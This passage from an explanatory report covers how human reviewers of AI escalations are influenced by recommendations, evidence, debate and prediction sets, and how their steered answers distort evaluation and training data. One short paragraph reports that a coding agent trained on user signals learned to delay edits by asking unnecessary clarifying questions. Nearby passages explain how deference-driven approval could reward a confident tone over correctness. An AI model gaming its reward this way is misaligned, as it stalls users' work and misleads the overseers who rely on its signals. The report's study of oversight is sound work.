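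Overlap between the reviewers' mistakes and the system's can remove most of the tree's advantage. The reviewer in the earlier example is right on 85% of the questions the system gets right but only 35% of those it gets wrong, or 75% overall. With two such reviewers, the tree is right 80.65% of the time, hardly better than the system alone, and stops only 2.45 of the 20 wrong deletions. The companion paper found a similar pattern in six datasets, four of them on topics that the ten also cover. In all six, the tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a three-person vote and used 28–44% fewer human answers, but it was less accurate than the AI alone. In such cases, the reason for using the tree has to be something other than accuracy, such as a legal requirement that a person approve each decision.

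Berger and colleagues simulated the confirmation tree using answers that people had given without AI. They paired each person with every other person who had judged the same case and calculated what the tree would have decided. This is a sensible use of existing data, but it compares one advised person with a procedure that sometimes uses two people. Part of the gain may come from the second opinion alone, and a comparison with two advised people would show how much.

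The calculation also assumes that people would answer the same way if they knew how the tree worked. The first reviewer might take less care, knowing that somebody else will settle any disagreement. If the bookkeeper, as tie-breaker, hears from the agent only when the owner has disagreed with it, and the agent usually proposes deleting things, the bookkeeper can work out who chose what before reading the question.

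## What to show with a query: a recommendation, options, evidence or arguments

An operator can leave the AI's choice out of the query altogether and show something else, rather than hiding the choice until the reviewer has answered. For example, the shop's agent has read the order history, so it could tell the owner what the inactive accounts contain without saying that it would delete them.

Each kind of content leaves the owner a different job.

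| The query contains | Example | What the owner still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A recommendation | "Delete (Recommended)" | Think of a reason to object |
| A recommendation with an explanation | "Delete, because nobody has logged in for three years" | Check the explanation and think of what it leaves out |
| Options to consider | "Archive or delete" | Compare them, and notice if a better one is missing |
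| Options to avoid | "Don't leave the accounts active" | Come up with a plan |
| Evidence | "These accounts hold 4,300 orders and some unused store credit" | Decide what follows from it |
| Arguments for both sides | A case for deleting and a case for archiving | Judge which case is stronger |

### Ten versions of a fact-checking task

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared several of these at Google DeepMind. People recruited online judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from the answers Google's chatbot Gemini gave to real users. A majority vote of three trained fact-checkers determined which sentences were accurate.

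An AI fact-checker judged the same sentences. It split each one into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict.

The AI was right 87.7% of the time. People working without it were right 75.1% of the time individually, and their majority vote on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote. Using people's votes on those sentences and the AI's verdicts on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

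The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with those 280 sentences, even though people already did better on them than the AI. They ran ten versions of the task at the same time, with an average of 72 people in each. One group had no help, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw two outputs with arguments for opposite verdicts.

| What people saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall | Independent information |
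|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 0.08 bits |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 0.14 bits |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | 0.08 bits |

The 45% and the figures in bits follow from the other results if we assume, for simplicity, that people treat verdicts of "accurate" and "inaccurate" alike.

Search results with quotes were the only kind of help that clearly improved overall accuracy. They helped when the AI's hidden verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. People who saw them still had to reach their own conclusion, and their answers carried nearly twice as much independent information as those of people without help.

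Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped people more when the AI was right, but made them about 16 points less accurate when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. The drop in accuracy with a verdict alone could be due to chance. An explanation gives people something to check, but it gives reasons for only one answer.

Jain and colleagues warned people in several places that the AI's output might mislead them. They also offered some of them a bonus of an hour's pay for each hour in which they were accurate enough, but this didn't reduce over-reliance on the AI's reasoning and verdicts.

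The evidence that quotes are better than no help is stronger than the evidence that they are better than every other format. Quotes clearly beat the verdict with a confidence score and the opposing arguments, but their lead over the remaining formats could be due to chance. People took longer with any kind of help than without it, and longest with search results alone. The design saved time by asking people about 280 sentences instead of 1,918.

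### Practice makes the help less useful

Jain and colleagues repeated the version with quotes and opened it to everyone who had taken part before. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combined with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences, these votes gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, the best result in the study.

Some of the gain from 89.3% to 91.3% probably came from practice, because the 89.3% figure used votes from the first round, when fewer people had done the task before. A third round supports this. People without help were individually right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, up from 67.3% in the second round. Combining the AI with their majority vote gave 90.3% overall, not clearly different from the 90.5% for the AI combined with the vote of people who saw quotes.

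The AI's full output now made these practiced raters less accurate. Those who saw its reasoning, verdicts and confidence score were right on 70.0% of the 280 sentences, compared with 74.1% without help. The AI was no worse than before, but the raters had improved, so following it now reduced their accuracy more. An operator who tests a format on new reviewers should therefore test it again a few months later.

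### One treatment, several to consider, or some to avoid

A trial with physicians seems to point the other way. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American critical care physicians to treat written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the physicians chose one of 14 to 16 plans that combined a decision about fluids with one about vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Five experts had rated every plan without seeing the AI's advice. A plan counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient, and because of ties, each patient had between one and four optimal plans.

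The AI found 100 similar past patients and ranked the treatments by how many of the patients given each one had died. In an analysis of 6,928 past patients, its choices seemed better overall than those of the original doctors. It did worse with complicated patients, and the researchers chose six complicated cases for the trial because physicians most want help with those.

Each physician saw one type of advice on all but one of their cases.

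| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The only statistically significant difference was between the group shown a recommended treatment and the group shown options to avoid. The recommendation's nine-point gain over no advice fell just short of significance (p = 0.077), and its lead over options to consider was less certain (p = 0.14). So the trial doesn't establish that the recommendation helped. It does show that experts can do better than the bad advice they receive, since always following the recommendation would have given an optimal choice only 31.8% of the time.

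### How the physicians adapted weak advice

Physicians who saw a recommended treatment chose exactly that plan in 27% of cases, compared with 8% among those without advice. They were about as likely to move to it when the advice was poor as when it was good. Many chose a neighboring plan that matched the recommendation on fluids or on vasopressors and was one step away on the other, which seems to have protected them from poor advice.

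The share of neighboring plans rose from 26% to 39% when the advice was poor and fell from 49% to 21% when it was good. Physicians given poor advice were far more likely to make an optimal choice if they chose a neighboring plan than if they chose something further away. In one case, the share who made the vasopressor conditional on how the patient responded to fluids rose by 24 percentage points, although the AI couldn't recommend conditional plans. The shop owner would do something similar by answering "Delete (Recommended)" with "export the orders first, then delete".

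Sivaraman and colleagues think that surprising advice made physicians reassess the patient. One physician wrote that it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Only seven participants made such comments, but five of them were in the group shown a single recommendation. That group was also more likely to report that the advice made them second-guess their plan.

The same numbers fit a simpler explanation, anchoring, in which every physician moved one step on the grid toward the recommendation, whatever its quality. When the advice was good, about half of the physicians would have chosen a neighboring plan without it, so one step would take them to the recommended plan. When the advice was poor, most would have started further away, so one step would take them to a plan next to the recommended one. Anchoring would have improved decisions here because the best plans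 often lay next to the poor recommendations, which could be luck with only six cases. The researchers also added this analysis after collecting the data, so it is better treated as a promising idea than as a finding.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The physicians did best with a direct recommendation, while the fact-checkers did best without one. Expertise may not explain the difference, even though an intensive care physician has more knowledge to check bad advice against than someone recruited online. The AI's full output became more harmful to the fact-checkers as they gained skill. The breast screening readers in the study by Taib and colleagues were also experts, and they missed more cancers when the AI had missed them.

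The quality of the advice doesn't explain the studies' different results well either. In both, the AI did worse than unaided people on the cases where it gave advice. The gap was larger in the sepsis study, which may have made the AI's mistakes easier to notice, but the fact-checkers had also been warned about mistakes.

The number of possible answers seems to matter more. The fact-checkers could choose among several ratings, but the researchers scored each rating as "accurate" or "inaccurate", so a person who moved toward a wrong verdict either kept a correct answer or switched to an incorrect one. A physician choosing among 14 to 16 plans could follow part of the advice and still reach an optimal plan. If this explains the difference, a recommendation should do more harm in an approve-or-deny request than in a question that lets the owner change the plan.

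The two groups also needed different kinds of help. The physicians already had each sepsis patient's history, test results and vital signs, so they needed help interpreting evidence. The fact-checkers started with a sentence and had to find the evidence, some of which was in the quotes. The shop's owner is more like the fact-checkers on technical questions, such as which other parts of the shop use the accounts, and more like the physicians on whether the bookkeeper needs the orders.

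The disagreement is also smaller than it seems. The sepsis trial had no group that saw evidence without advice, and its recommendation was short. It gave a treatment, a "low risk" label and a few words on where the estimate came from. The fact-checking study found clear over-reliance on verdicts shown with reasoning or a confidence score, but not on verdicts shown alone. Both results fit a rule of keeping recommendations plain, although neither study tested that rule directly.

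### The number of options is a hint too

Even when the agent doesn't mark a favorite, its choice of what to put on the list can steer the answer.

In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (2025), Altinger, Maher and colleagues gave 402 American physicians two written cases, each with an existing treatment plan. In one, a patient with back pain wanted more of an opioid painkiller. Physicians could keep the opioid or switch to an anti-inflammatory drug. Some had one such drug to choose from, while others had two, three or four with similar risks and benefits.

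In the opioid case, 31% of physicians switched when the list offered one alternative, and 55%, 59% and 55% switched when it offered two, three and four. Physicians choosing at random would have switched 50%, 67%, 75% and 80% of the time, so random choice doesn't explain a rate that jumps at two alternatives and then levels off. Across both cases, offering more than one alternative raised switching from 44% to 62%. Altinger and colleagues suggest that physicians may read the makeup of a list as an implicit recommendation.

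An influential older experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir found the opposite. Adding a second drug made physicians more likely to stay with the existing plan, supposedly because the choice had become harder. The newer trial was larger in scope, with two cases and randomly chosen drugs, but neither trial shows which answer was better for the patient.

A coding agent could do the same by accident. A list of "Delete now", "Delete after 30 days" and "Archive" might produce more deletions than a list of "Delete" and "Archive", even though the owner's real choice is whether to keep the records. The agent could avoid this by asking first whether to keep them, and asking about timing only if the answer is no.

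Longer lists are still useful when the agent doesn't know what the user wants. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a shopping assistant can rely on the user to describe their wishes more precisely or show more products. In the model, the best mix depends on how much effort each takes.

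### Short lists with a stated chance of being right

A prediction set is a list of answers built to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method, conformal prediction, which works with any model that scores each possible answer.

Suppose the agent sorts inactive accounts into four treatments and the owner has already settled 99 of them correctly. The agent looks up the probability it had given to the right treatment for each of those 99 accounts and ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest. For a 90% guarantee, the cutoff is the one in position

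(99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90

If this probability is 15%, for example, then for each new account the agent lists every treatment to which it gives a probability of at least 15%.

| Treatment | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 92% | 48% |
| Archive | 5% | 30% |
| Merge with a duplicate | 2% | 17% |
| Keep active | 1% | 5% |
| List shown to the owner | Delete | Delete, archive, merge |

If a new account is like the earlier ones, the probability the agent gives its right treatment is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The right treatment therefore has a 90% chance of ranking in the top 90 and making the list. The agent's probabilities don't have to be accurate for this to work, but bad ones make the lists longer.

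The guarantee is an average over all accounts, so the lists could be right 99% of the time for easy accounts and 60% for hard ones. It also fails if the new accounts differ from the old ones. If the tax audit began last week, the 99 earlier decisions don't reflect it.

A guarantee about the list also doesn't guarantee that the person will answer correctly. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that it is still unclear how much these sets help people make decisions, because people can use the same set in many ways. The owner might take the first item, compare them all, or treat a long list as a sign that the agent is very unsure.

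Cresswell and colleagues tested the lists on three tasks, including recognizing objects photographed from odd angles. Some people always saw the model's three most likely answers. Others saw prediction sets, which contained the right answer about as often but averaged only 1.7 to 2.5 items. People were more accurate with the prediction sets in all three tasks. Prediction sets vary in length and are shorter when the model is sure, so people can also tell from the length when to be careful.

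### Whether people may leave the list

Several designs force people to choose from the list. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) compared a strict version with one that added an "Other" option, and people did better with the strict version. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains that people who could leave the list sometimes answered correctly when the right answer was missing from it, but more often answered wrongly when the right answer was there.

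*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended this to a series of decisions. In the experiment, 1,600 people played a game in which they fought a wildfire one tile at a time. An AI scored the burning tiles from 0 to 1, and players could choose only tiles that scored close enough to the best one. A setting between 0 and 1 controlled how close the scores had to be. At 0, players had almost no choice but to follow the AI, and at 1 they could choose any burning tile.

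With a good intermediate level of restriction on their moves, players scored about 30% higher than people playing alone and over 2% higher than the AI alone. Outscoring the AI is unusual when it is much better than unaided players, as it was here, because adding people often lowers the score. The restriction stopped players from making their worst moves while leaving them the close decisions.

Strict lists, which limit the reviewer to the options shown, are less suitable when the reviewer is there to catch the system's mistakes. If the list contains only "Delete", the reviewer's answer adds no independent information, and if the right answer is missing, the reviewer can't supply it. For a yes/no question, the list either contains one answer, which leaves the reviewer no choice, or both, which gives no advice, so the method only determines which questions the reviewer gets to answer. Adding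 an "Other" option may lower average accuracy but still be worthwhile if a few of the errors it prevents would have been disastrous.

### Arguments for both sides

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a human decides which is right. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI arguing for one answer, which resembles a recommendation with an explanation.

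In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half accepted the scientific consensus and half were skeptical of it. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single advocate left it about the same (61.4% before, 60.0% after). Most of debate's advantage came from people who accepted the consensus, who switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9% of debates and 23% of sessions with one advocate. For the skeptics, the difference in final accuracy between the two methods could be due to chance.

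The single advocate argued for the wrong answer about half the time, because the researchers assigned its side at random. Few operators would deploy a system that unreliable. When the advocate was right, people ended up right 84% of the time, and when it was wrong, 37% of the time. If they responded in the same way to an advocate that was right on 80% of questions, like the system in the running example, their accuracy would be

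0.80 × 84% + 0.20 × 37% = 75%

which is better than the 70% from debate. The two methods break even when the advocate is right about 70% of the time. But people would still catch only 37% of a reliable advocate's mistakes, and probably fewer once they had learned to trust it. Debate therefore looks more useful for catching errors than for raising the average accuracy of decisions made with a good system.

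An experiment with a more realistic system fits this pattern. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people hard questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question an AI whose direct answers were right 75% of the time, and they knew it was usually right. Half first read its arguments for both possible answers.

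People who read the arguments deferred less to the AI. The odds they gave to its answer rose about threefold, compared with fivefold among people who hadn't read the arguments. They were also more accurate when the AI was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, a difference that could be due to chance, and neither group beat the AI. By one measure, people who read the arguments gave less accurate probabilities, whereas debate had improved them in the COVID-19 study.

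In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, argued about little-known scientific developments. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, while a single advocate again made no clear difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its rise may just be a return toward that level. The percentages imply groups of 92 and 80 people, too few to be sure that the nine-point gap in their final scores is real.

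People who were confident in their answers after reading a debate were right more often. Of everyone who read a debate, including those who then discussed it in groups, 61% were right, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident. An operator could therefore accept the confident answers and send the others to a second reviewer.

In the fact-checking study, showing people arguments for both verdicts didn't help them when the AI was right or hurt them when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suspect that many people ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other kind of help. They also hadn't trained their model to argue for both sides, so better arguments might have worked.

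Length is a serious problem for escalations. Each task in the COVID-19 study took about 11 minutes, and the questions about law, medicine and Lojban took about seven. Nobody will spend that long reviewing a routine command, though an owner might before permanently deleting 1,200 customer accounts.

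## When the answers become labels and training data

Whatever the query shows, the owner's answer can remain in use long after the accounts are gone. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its Tab model on which suggestions users accept and reject, and that model handles over 400 million requests a day. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub jumps on the bandwagon and will use your data to train*, GitHub may collect the Copilot outputs that users accept or modify, and train models on them if the user's settings allow it.

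Developers who do this treat each answer as a correct label, even though someone who saw a recommendation first may only have copied it.

### Scoring a system against its reviewers

Suppose the operator in the running example scores the system by how often its recommendations match the reviewer's stored answers. If the reviewer never defers, the two agree on 65 of the 100 questions, so the system scores 65% although it is right 80% of the time. The 15-point gap comes from the 25 questions where the reviewer's answer, and so the label, is wrong. The system was right on 20 of these but is marked wrong, and it made the same mistake as the reviewer on the other 5 but is marked right.

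Every copied answer is a guaranteed match. At a deference rate of d, the score is therefore

d + (1 − d) × 0.65

which gives 82.5% when the reviewer copies half the time and 96.5% when the reviewer copies 90% of the time. At a deference rate of about 43% the two distortions cancel and the score is exactly 80%, but only by luck.

An operator who knows that the labels are independent and right 75% of the time can correct the score:

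(0.65 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.80

If the reviewer copies half the time, the same formula gives 115%, so the operator can at least tell that something is wrong. If the reviewer copies 20% of the time, it gives 94%, which is wrong but believable.

Steered labels, given by people who could see a recommendation, also favor the system that made it. Suppose the operator uses the same stored labels to test a better system, which is right 90% of the time and whose errors are independent of the old system's and the reviewer's.

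| Deference rate | Score of the old system (right 80%) | Score of the new system (right 90%) | Wrong recommendations stored as correct (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 70% | 5 |
| 50% | 82.5% | 72% | 12.5 |
| 90% | 96.5% | 73.6% | 18.5 |

Independent labels understate the accuracy of both systems but rank them correctly. With steered labels, the operator would keep the worse system.

### How far suggestions move the labels

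Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this inflation in an experiment with 410 online workers. In the main part, workers read quotes from conversations about health and vaccination in New York and chose which of 20 themes applied, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Some worked without help. Others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, shown as text, as text that named an AI as the source, or as highlighted options on the answer form. Five people labeled each of 200 quotes, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

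| Measure | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's themes that the majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's themes that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's score against the workers' labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The third row shows the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses themes or adds wrong ones. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its score rose only because the workers' labels changed. For Llama, a model from Meta, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when workers had seen Llama's suggestions instead.

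The labels changed most where people and the model had disagreed. GPT-4's score stayed at 0.81 for quotes about life after the pandemic, but rose from 0.28 to 0.82 for quotes about trust in community organizations. One motive for getting vaccinated, "Basing decisions on data", rose from 4 quotes to 19, which took it from the rarest of three motives to a tie for second. A health department using these labels could have drawn a different conclusion about why people got vaccinated.

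Workers who saw the suggestions took longer, possibly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. They felt they understood the task better, but failed simple comprehension checks about as often as workers who didn't see the suggestions.

The aided labels may still have been better. The themes are a matter of interpretation, and a suggestion can point out one that a reader missed. But agreement between reviewers, the usual check on label quality, can't show whether the labels improved, because copying the same recommendations also raises agreement. In the running example, two independent reviewers would agree on 62.5% of questions, and two who each copy 90% of the recommendations would agree on 93%, even if neither had become better at the task.

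Suggestions can be worth having when the model is good and the task has firm rules. Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, had people mark the grammatical structure of sentences, either from scratch or by correcting the output of a highly accurate program. Correcting was faster, and the labels were more consistent and no worse in quality. Such labels can still overstate the accuracy of the program that suggested them, because any mistake that people overlook counts as correct. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) measured this effect on the scores of similar programs.

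### Which errors people leave in

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested which wrong suggestions people catch. They asked 2,784 online workers to check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The workers thought an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them and planted the errors.

The researchers randomly varied whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, whether workers who rejected a figure had to type in the correct one, and whether the most accurate tenth of workers would earn a bonus. They then scored each worker on the last seven figures, four of which were wrong.

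A worker who accepted every suggested figure would have scored 43%, so the workers, who scored 66–68%, were clearly checking some of them. Those who had to type in a correction rejected fewer figures, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who only had to click "incorrect", and the gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other differences. The extra work therefore changed the kind of mistakes in the labels more than the number. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that rejecting a suggestion takes no more effort than accepting it.

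The bonus and the quality of the first three figures made no clear difference. But among the 1,230 workers who had answered a survey a week earlier, those skeptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. An AI company that uses its own enthusiastic staff as reviewers may therefore get labels that are too favorable to its system.

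Workers caught 82% of errors that looked like typos and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. A model trained on these labels would therefore get few corrections for that last kind of error. Every worker saw suggestions, though, so the experiment can't show how many of these mistakes people would have made alone.

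Omissions may be even harder to catch. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) found that clinical experts corrected a model's errors but took less initiative. In the shop, the owner might correct a wrong date in the agent's proposal but not add that the orders matter for the audit.

### Training on steered labels

When developers train a system on labels steered by its own recommendations, they teach it to repeat its errors. These labels still look better than independent ones if developers only count correct answers. When overseers defer to the recommendation 90% of the time, 79.5% of their labels are right, compared with 75% of independent labels.

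The simple count doesn't show whether the errors follow a pattern. Suppose the agent always recommends deleting accounts with recent orders, when the right answer is always "Archive". Reviewers working independently choose "Archive" 75% of the time, and their mistakes are random. A model trained on many such cases can learn the majority answer and become more accurate than any one reviewer. But if the reviewers copy the recommendation in 90% of cases, only 7.5% of the labels are "Archive", and the model learns to delete the accounts. "Archive" is no longer the majority label once reviewers copy a third of the recommendations, because (1 − 1/3) × 0.75 = 0.5.

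Developers can also use approval as a reward, so that training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever people approved. A reviewer who never defers approves 75% of the right recommendations and 25% of the wrong ones, which gives the model a 50-point advantage for being right. If the reviewer defers 90% of the time, those figures rise to 97.5% and 92.5%, and the advantage shrinks to 5 points. If a more confident tone raised approvals by 6 points, the model would gain more from the tone than from being right.

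Rewards of this kind can also affect when an agent escalates. Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on signals from real users and produces a new version every five hours. According to a summary of the company's post on daily.dev, users kept more of the agent's edits and sent fewer dissatisfied replies. But the model also learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary clarifying questions.

Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) analyzed the effects of repeated training of this kind in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*. In their model, a company trains each version of its system to match what people decided with the previous version's help. The next version improves if people with advice do better than the version advising them, and deteriorates if they do worse. The company can't tell which is happening without finding out the right answers, because the new version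 matches its labels either way.

Their experiment gives some reason for optimism. They asked 1,408 people to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit under a weight limit. People whose model reached 72% of the best possible value reached 89% themselves, and those whose model reached 92% reached about 93%. Repeatedly training models on people's answers would therefore probably settle at around 92%, slightly above the 91% that people reached alone. But the screen showed the value of both the person's solution and the model's, so people could easily see which was better. The shop's owner has no such figure for "Delete" and "Archive". Sühr and colleagues also inferred the later rounds from a single round of answers instead of running them.

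A model's bias can grow even as its accuracy rises. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) simulated an image classifier that labeled 50% or 80% of its new training data over 90 rounds. The classifier labeled more and more pictures as dogs, and this bias grew faster when it supplied 80% of the labels. Its overall accuracy still improved in both cases, because the training set grew tenfold.

### One recommendation, many reviewers

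Ten reviewers who approve a label may all have copied the same recommendation, so the label may be less reliable than their agreement suggests. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this by adding an AI to the model of information cascades, in which Carol copied Ann and Bob. Each person has a private impression and sees the AI's prediction and everyone's earlier answers.

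If the AI is at least as accurate as one person's private impression, as in the running example, the cascade starts with the first person, so after ten approvals the odds that deletion is right are still 4 to 1, the same as from the recommendation alone. Someone who mistook the approvals for ten independent judgments, each worth odds of 3 to 1, would put the odds at 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1.

A weaker AI leaves people room to correct it, because early reviewers still act on their own views. If each person's own view is right with probability q, and the AI is less accurate than that, the group settles on the right answer with probability

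q / (1 − q + q²) when the AI is right

q² / (1 − q + q²) when the AI is wrong

With q at 0.75, these are 92% and 69%. A group advised by a system that is right 70% of the time would therefore be right 85% of the time, compared with 80% if it copied the stronger system. It would be right 88% of the time if it had the stronger system but each person gave its advice slightly less weight than their own view.

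People do seem to hold back in this way. Lu and colleagues reanalyzed 480 sequences in which 11 people in turn judged whether a news story was true, some of them with the help of an AI that was right 75% of the time. On their own, people did barely better than chance, so ideal reasoners would have copied the AI from the start. People who formed an impression before seeing the AI's prediction gave the prediction, on average, about half the weight of their own impression. But about 20% gave it at least as much weight, which is enough to start a cascade. The prediction carried the same weight as 3.5 earlier people's answers when it came after the person's own impression, and 6.1 when it came before.

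One remedy is to show each reviewer a prediction from a different model. In simulations with people who trusted a strong AI too much, a group's chance of recovering from a wrong prediction rose from zero to about 97% with this remedy. However, the simulated models made errors independently, and real ones may not. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-4's and Llama's labels agreed more with each other (0.62) than with the unaided workers' labels (0.47 and 0.44).

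### Keeping stored answers usable

The easiest precaution is to store what the reviewer saw along with the answer. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) recommend this for evaluating AI models that grade medical text, in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*. For an escalation, the record should include the options in the order shown, any recommendation or preselected option, and any earlier reviewers' answers that were on the screen. It should also show whether a person chose the answer or the question timed out. Otherwise, a developer might mistake a default that Codex applied in planning mode for a user's consent.

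Developers can also try to judge how reliable each answer is. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a method for turning programmers' replies to a coding assistant into rewards. A language model records both what the programmer expressed and whether the programmer's evaluation was fair. This might filter out a hasty "looks good", but the language model could miss the same errors as the assistant.

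Operators also need some answers from reviewers who saw no recommendation. Medicine has a similar problem, because a high risk score may lead doctors to treat a patient who then stays healthy, and a model retrained on that outcome will underestimate the risk. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) proposes leaving some patients without a score and offers two methods for deciding how many. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, discuss whether that is fair to those patients. In most escalations, withholding the recommendation does less harm, mainly taking some of the reviewer's time and perhaps causing a few worse decisions. In the running example, if the operator knows that reviewers are right 75% of the time, 400 unaided answers would yield an estimate of 80% for the system's accuracy,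 give or take about nine points.

These answers should preferably come from people who haven't been working with suggestions. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) found that suggestions shifted annotators' labels in two fields, and that in one of them the shift persisted after the suggestions stopped.

Having people judge first also produces unaided answers, and *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labeled texts by attributes of their authors, used this order for that reason. An expert then reviewed the cases where the annotators and the model disagreed. That review can't uncover cases where both made the same mistake, so Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend also checking a random sample of agreements, with auditors who don't see the AI's verdict. Checking agreements matters most when reviewers often defer to the AI. At a deference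 rate of 90%, 100 questions produce 3.5 disagreements, which contain only 1.5 of the system's 20 mistakes. The other 18.5 are among the agreements.

Operators can also give less weight to answers that are probably copies of the recommendation. At 90% deference, a "yes" is only slightly more likely after a right recommendation (97.5%) than after a wrong one (92.5%), so it multiplies the odds that the recommendation is right by 1.05, compared with 3 for an independent "yes". On a log scale, where independent pieces of evidence add up, the likely copy counts about a twentieth as much. A "no" still divides the odds by 3, because a reviewer who copies the recommendation never says "no". If operators discard every answer from a reviewer who nearly always agrees, they also lose that reviewer's objections, which are as informative as anyone's.

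A model can also count one answer several times if the answer reappears in summaries and later conversations. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small language models to count each observation once, however many reports repeated it. After eight repetitions, these models' estimates drifted about 90% less than those of models with ordinary training, and they responded more accurately to new evidence. But the researchers told the models which earlier report each repeat came from. If nobody recorded that three approvals in the shop's log came from the same "Delete (Recommended)", a model trained this way would have no basis for counting them as one.

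## Choosing which queries carry a recommendation, and testing that review works

An operator who wants people to answer some queries unaided has to decide which ones to send without a recommendation. The operator must first decide which queries should go to a person at all. If people see only the hard cases, the system's recommendations on those cases may not help them much.

### When the AI should decide alone

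*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) bases this choice on a single curve, V(x). In the August 2026 version, an AI gives each yes/no question a probability x that "yes" is right. The probabilities are calibrated, so "yes" is right in 70% of the cases where x is 0.7. V(x) is the chance that a person who sees x answers correctly.

If the AI decides alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). To get the most right answers, an operator should let it do so whenever

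max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

and send the other cases to a person. An ideal reasoner would never do worse than max(x, 1 − x), because they could copy the AI whenever they had nothing to add. Automation therefore raises accuracy only where people make poor use of what the AI tells them.

Agarwal and colleagues measured V in 2024 by asking 1,501 Americans to each judge whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o, then a leading model, supplied the probabilities without internet access, while participants could search the web and earned more for right answers. Participants did worse than the AI whenever x was below 0.33 or above 0.69. When x was 0.5, meaning the AI was only guessing, they were right 62% of the time.

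A second group of 2,000 people then judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies.

| Policy | Right answers | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's view | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three rounded probabilities | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
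| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its view | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The times are averages over all statements, counting those the AI decided as zero seconds. If the AI had decided every statement, it would have been right 73.3% of the time.

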